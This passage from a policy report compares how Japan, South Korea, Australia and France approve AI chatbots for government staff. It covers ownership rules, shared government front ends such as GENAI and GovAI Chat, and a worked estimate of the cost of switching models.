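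A separate AI standard covers model behaviour. Mallesons says the standard makes it mandatory to monitor a system's performance, safety and reliability after it goes live. But when the DTA (2025) published the standard, it only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it, so an agency can approve a chatbot based on its IRAP report alone.

### How much the rules explain

Japan and South Korea are the most useful comparison because both have several companies that develop large models. Korea restricted at least one large AI tender to its own companies, and Korean models now run on the government's shared platform. Japan let foreign clouds qualify, so GENAI started with American models and added Japanese ones later, as a trial. The difference suggests that nationality rules change which models staff use. It could also reflect the quality of the models when each government chose, or Korea's closed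 networks, which favour suppliers willing to install their models on site. Australia is a less useful comparison because it has no developer comparable to Mistral or Upstage that an ownership rule could protect.

Ownership rules still don't reward safety. A French office can't choose a safer American model from an American host, and it might choose a less safe French one just because it is available. The best argument for these rules is that they also keep out foreign services that officials have reason to distrust. Japan gets some of the same protection without a ban. Its guideline cites an earlier warning about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It also requires agencies to consult the national cybersecurity office, even about free tools, because a foreign government may censor or seize data on servers in its territory.

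It is unknown whether AI use is more or less concentrated in these countries than in the United States. None of the four governments is known to publish how many staff use each model. Japan's figure of 180,000 counts people with access, and its Digital Agency tracks actual use but keeps the logs private. The available evidence consists of lists of permitted tools, which don't show which tools are used most.

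Several governments have reduced the cost of leaving a model, however, by building their own front end. Staff log in to a government application and choose among models behind it. GENAI works this way, and so does GovAI Chat, an Australian tool that began trials in April 2026. The OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026) describes it as government-controlled and hosted in Australia. In the earlier example, an agency that paid 40 to move to a better tool would do so only if the tool arrived less than 16 months late. Suppose that a shared front end cuts the cost to 5, because staff keep the same screens and habits. Then the agency moves if

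(10 − 8) × (36 − delay) > 5

which holds for any delay under 33.5 months. A vendor's early approval would then be worth very little. Programs that staff have tuned to one model would still cost something to move, and this cost may grow, since the Digital Agency added tools in October 2026 that let staff build their own AI agents (Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*).

A government front end can also tie an agency to the cloud that hosts it. The Digital Agency wants to avoid depending on any one product, and it has published part of GENAI's code so that others can run it. In about February 2027, it plans to release a kit for running models on Sakura's cloud instead of a foreign one. It also planned to open a new competition for Japanese models, with another test, in November 2026 and to pay for the winners from April 2027. A summary of how the first five performed is due this winter. Seeing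 the agency keep Claude or Nova after a published comparison, or replace them because of one, would be better evidence of whether early arrivals keep their place than any list of approved products.
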